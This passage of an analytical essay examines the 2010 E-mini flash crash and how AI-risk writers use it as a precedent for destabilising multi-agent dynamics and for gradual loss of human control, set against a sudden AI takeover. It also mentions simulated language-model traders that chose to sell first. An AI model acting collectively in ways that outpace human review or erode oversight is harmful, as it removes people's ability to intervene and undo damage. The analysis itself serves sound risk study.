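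The Chicago Fed's article is the nearest in time and the most concrete, but nearly all its examples are of errors at a single firm. In 2003, a US trading firm became insolvent within 16 seconds after an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to notice the insolvency. In 2007, a trader at Credit Suisse changed an algorithm's settings and set off a loop that sent 600,000 messages to the New York Stock Exchange in 20 minutes. The article discusses joint harm in only one sentence, and there too the harm starts with an error: these programs sometimes trade with each other, so a wrong price from one could affect another's strategy.

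None of these warnings describes what happened in the E-mini, where a seller tied its pace to trading volume while other programs raised that volume by passing contracts around. Writers with 1987 in mind worried about many traders using one rule, while a largely separate group worried about fast programs, mostly about mistakes. The warnings also deserve slightly less weight because people look up the ones that came true. Still, they are enough to show that people could have known automated selling can amplify itself. A firm that ran a sale of this size without regard to price in May 2010 could fairly have been expected to know that, though not how far the price would fall.

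### The 2010 crash in writing on AI risk

Writers on AI use the crash to argue that groups of agents can be dangerous even when no single agent is. Hammond and colleagues treat it as the leading example of "destabilising dynamics", runaway effects among agents that adapt to one another. In a footnote, they call the book spiral "amusing and fortunately harmless".

Their argument also applies beyond trading. If agents follow fixed rules, only their actions and surroundings change over time, but if they learn, the rules change as well. A single program using Q-learning will, under modest conditions, settle on the best policy, but several learning together with partly conflicting aims can cycle without ever settling. Some theoretical work finds that chaotic behaviour becomes normal as the number of agents grows, though Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of it in frontier AI systems when they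 wrote.

They also argue that aligning each AI agent, or making it act on the wishes of the person it works for, is not enough, because capable agents with very similar aims can still produce disastrous results together. The crash only partly supports this. The sell program followed its instructions, but Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the way it sold cost its owner a lot of money, and a program that follows instructions against its owner's interests is hardly aligned. The high-frequency traders are a better example, since their programs served their firms well that day and still added to the fall.

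Hammond and colleagues add that instability can come from agents acting in step because they read the same signals and use similar strategies. They expect this to get much worse if a few AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. Like Danielsson and Shin's theory, their explanation fits the share-trading firms of 2010 better than the E-mini market.

Chin uses the crash differently, as a precedent for gradual loss of control, in which small disruptions weaken a system's resilience over a long period until one critical event tips it into catastrophe. Chin contrasts this with a sudden takeover by a single powerful AI system, using the 1973 Chilean coup as the precedent. The E-mini collapsed within minutes, but the move to automated trading had taken years, and Chin argues that this slow change is what matters. A technology can spread and become entrenched without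 any dramatic jump in ability, and still fail suddenly.

This is a reasonable use of the case, but it covers only part of the theory. The crash did not kill anyone or reduce human autonomy, as Chin acknowledges, and it falls far below the paper's threshold for a catastrophe, which is something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. In the scenario that Chin works out in detail, AI displaces workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive. Nothing like that happened in the E-mini, so the crash can illustrate how a sudden failure follows a gradual growth in dependence but not how people lose control of an economy.

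Three differences limit both comparisons, and better agents would change each of them in a different way.

The programs of 2010 were simple. More capable agents might remove the crudest cause of the crash, since an agent that takes the price into account can stop selling when the price collapses, and one that reasons about other traders might recognise that they are passing the same contracts back and forth. But understanding the danger does not always help, because if every agent expects the others to sell, selling first is the sensible choice. Copies of one language model reasoned this way in the simulated fund. Capable agents are also harder to check in advance. An inspector can read the rule "sell 9 per cent of the last minute's volume" in a few seconds, but an agent that learns may behave differently among new rivals than it did in tests.

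Another is that prices recovered within the hour, because people and programs outside the loop had some idea of what the shares were worth and came back to buy. Agents that can estimate value would make such recoveries more likely, unless they all make the same mistake, as language-model traders did after reading the same misleading commentary. A very fast fall can also reverse very fast, but it leaves no time for a person to step in, so any rescue has to be automatic, like the pause in the E-mini. What the agents control matters more than their speed. Hammond and colleagues list military conflicts among the things that feedback loops can lead to, and deaths from an escalation cannot be reversed. Chin's slow process did not reverse in 2010 either. Exchanges added safeguards around the programs, and trading stayed automated.

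Finally, the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades. They could do this because they had a full record of the trades, had the authority to undo them, and could still reach the shares and the money. Hammond and colleagues suggest building similar ways to undo AI agents' actions, which would have to work across many firms and services without shared rules. Faster agents would make this harder whenever they can act on a transaction's result before anyone reviews it, much as some items sold for a penny in December 2014 left Amazon's warehouses before anyone could stop them.
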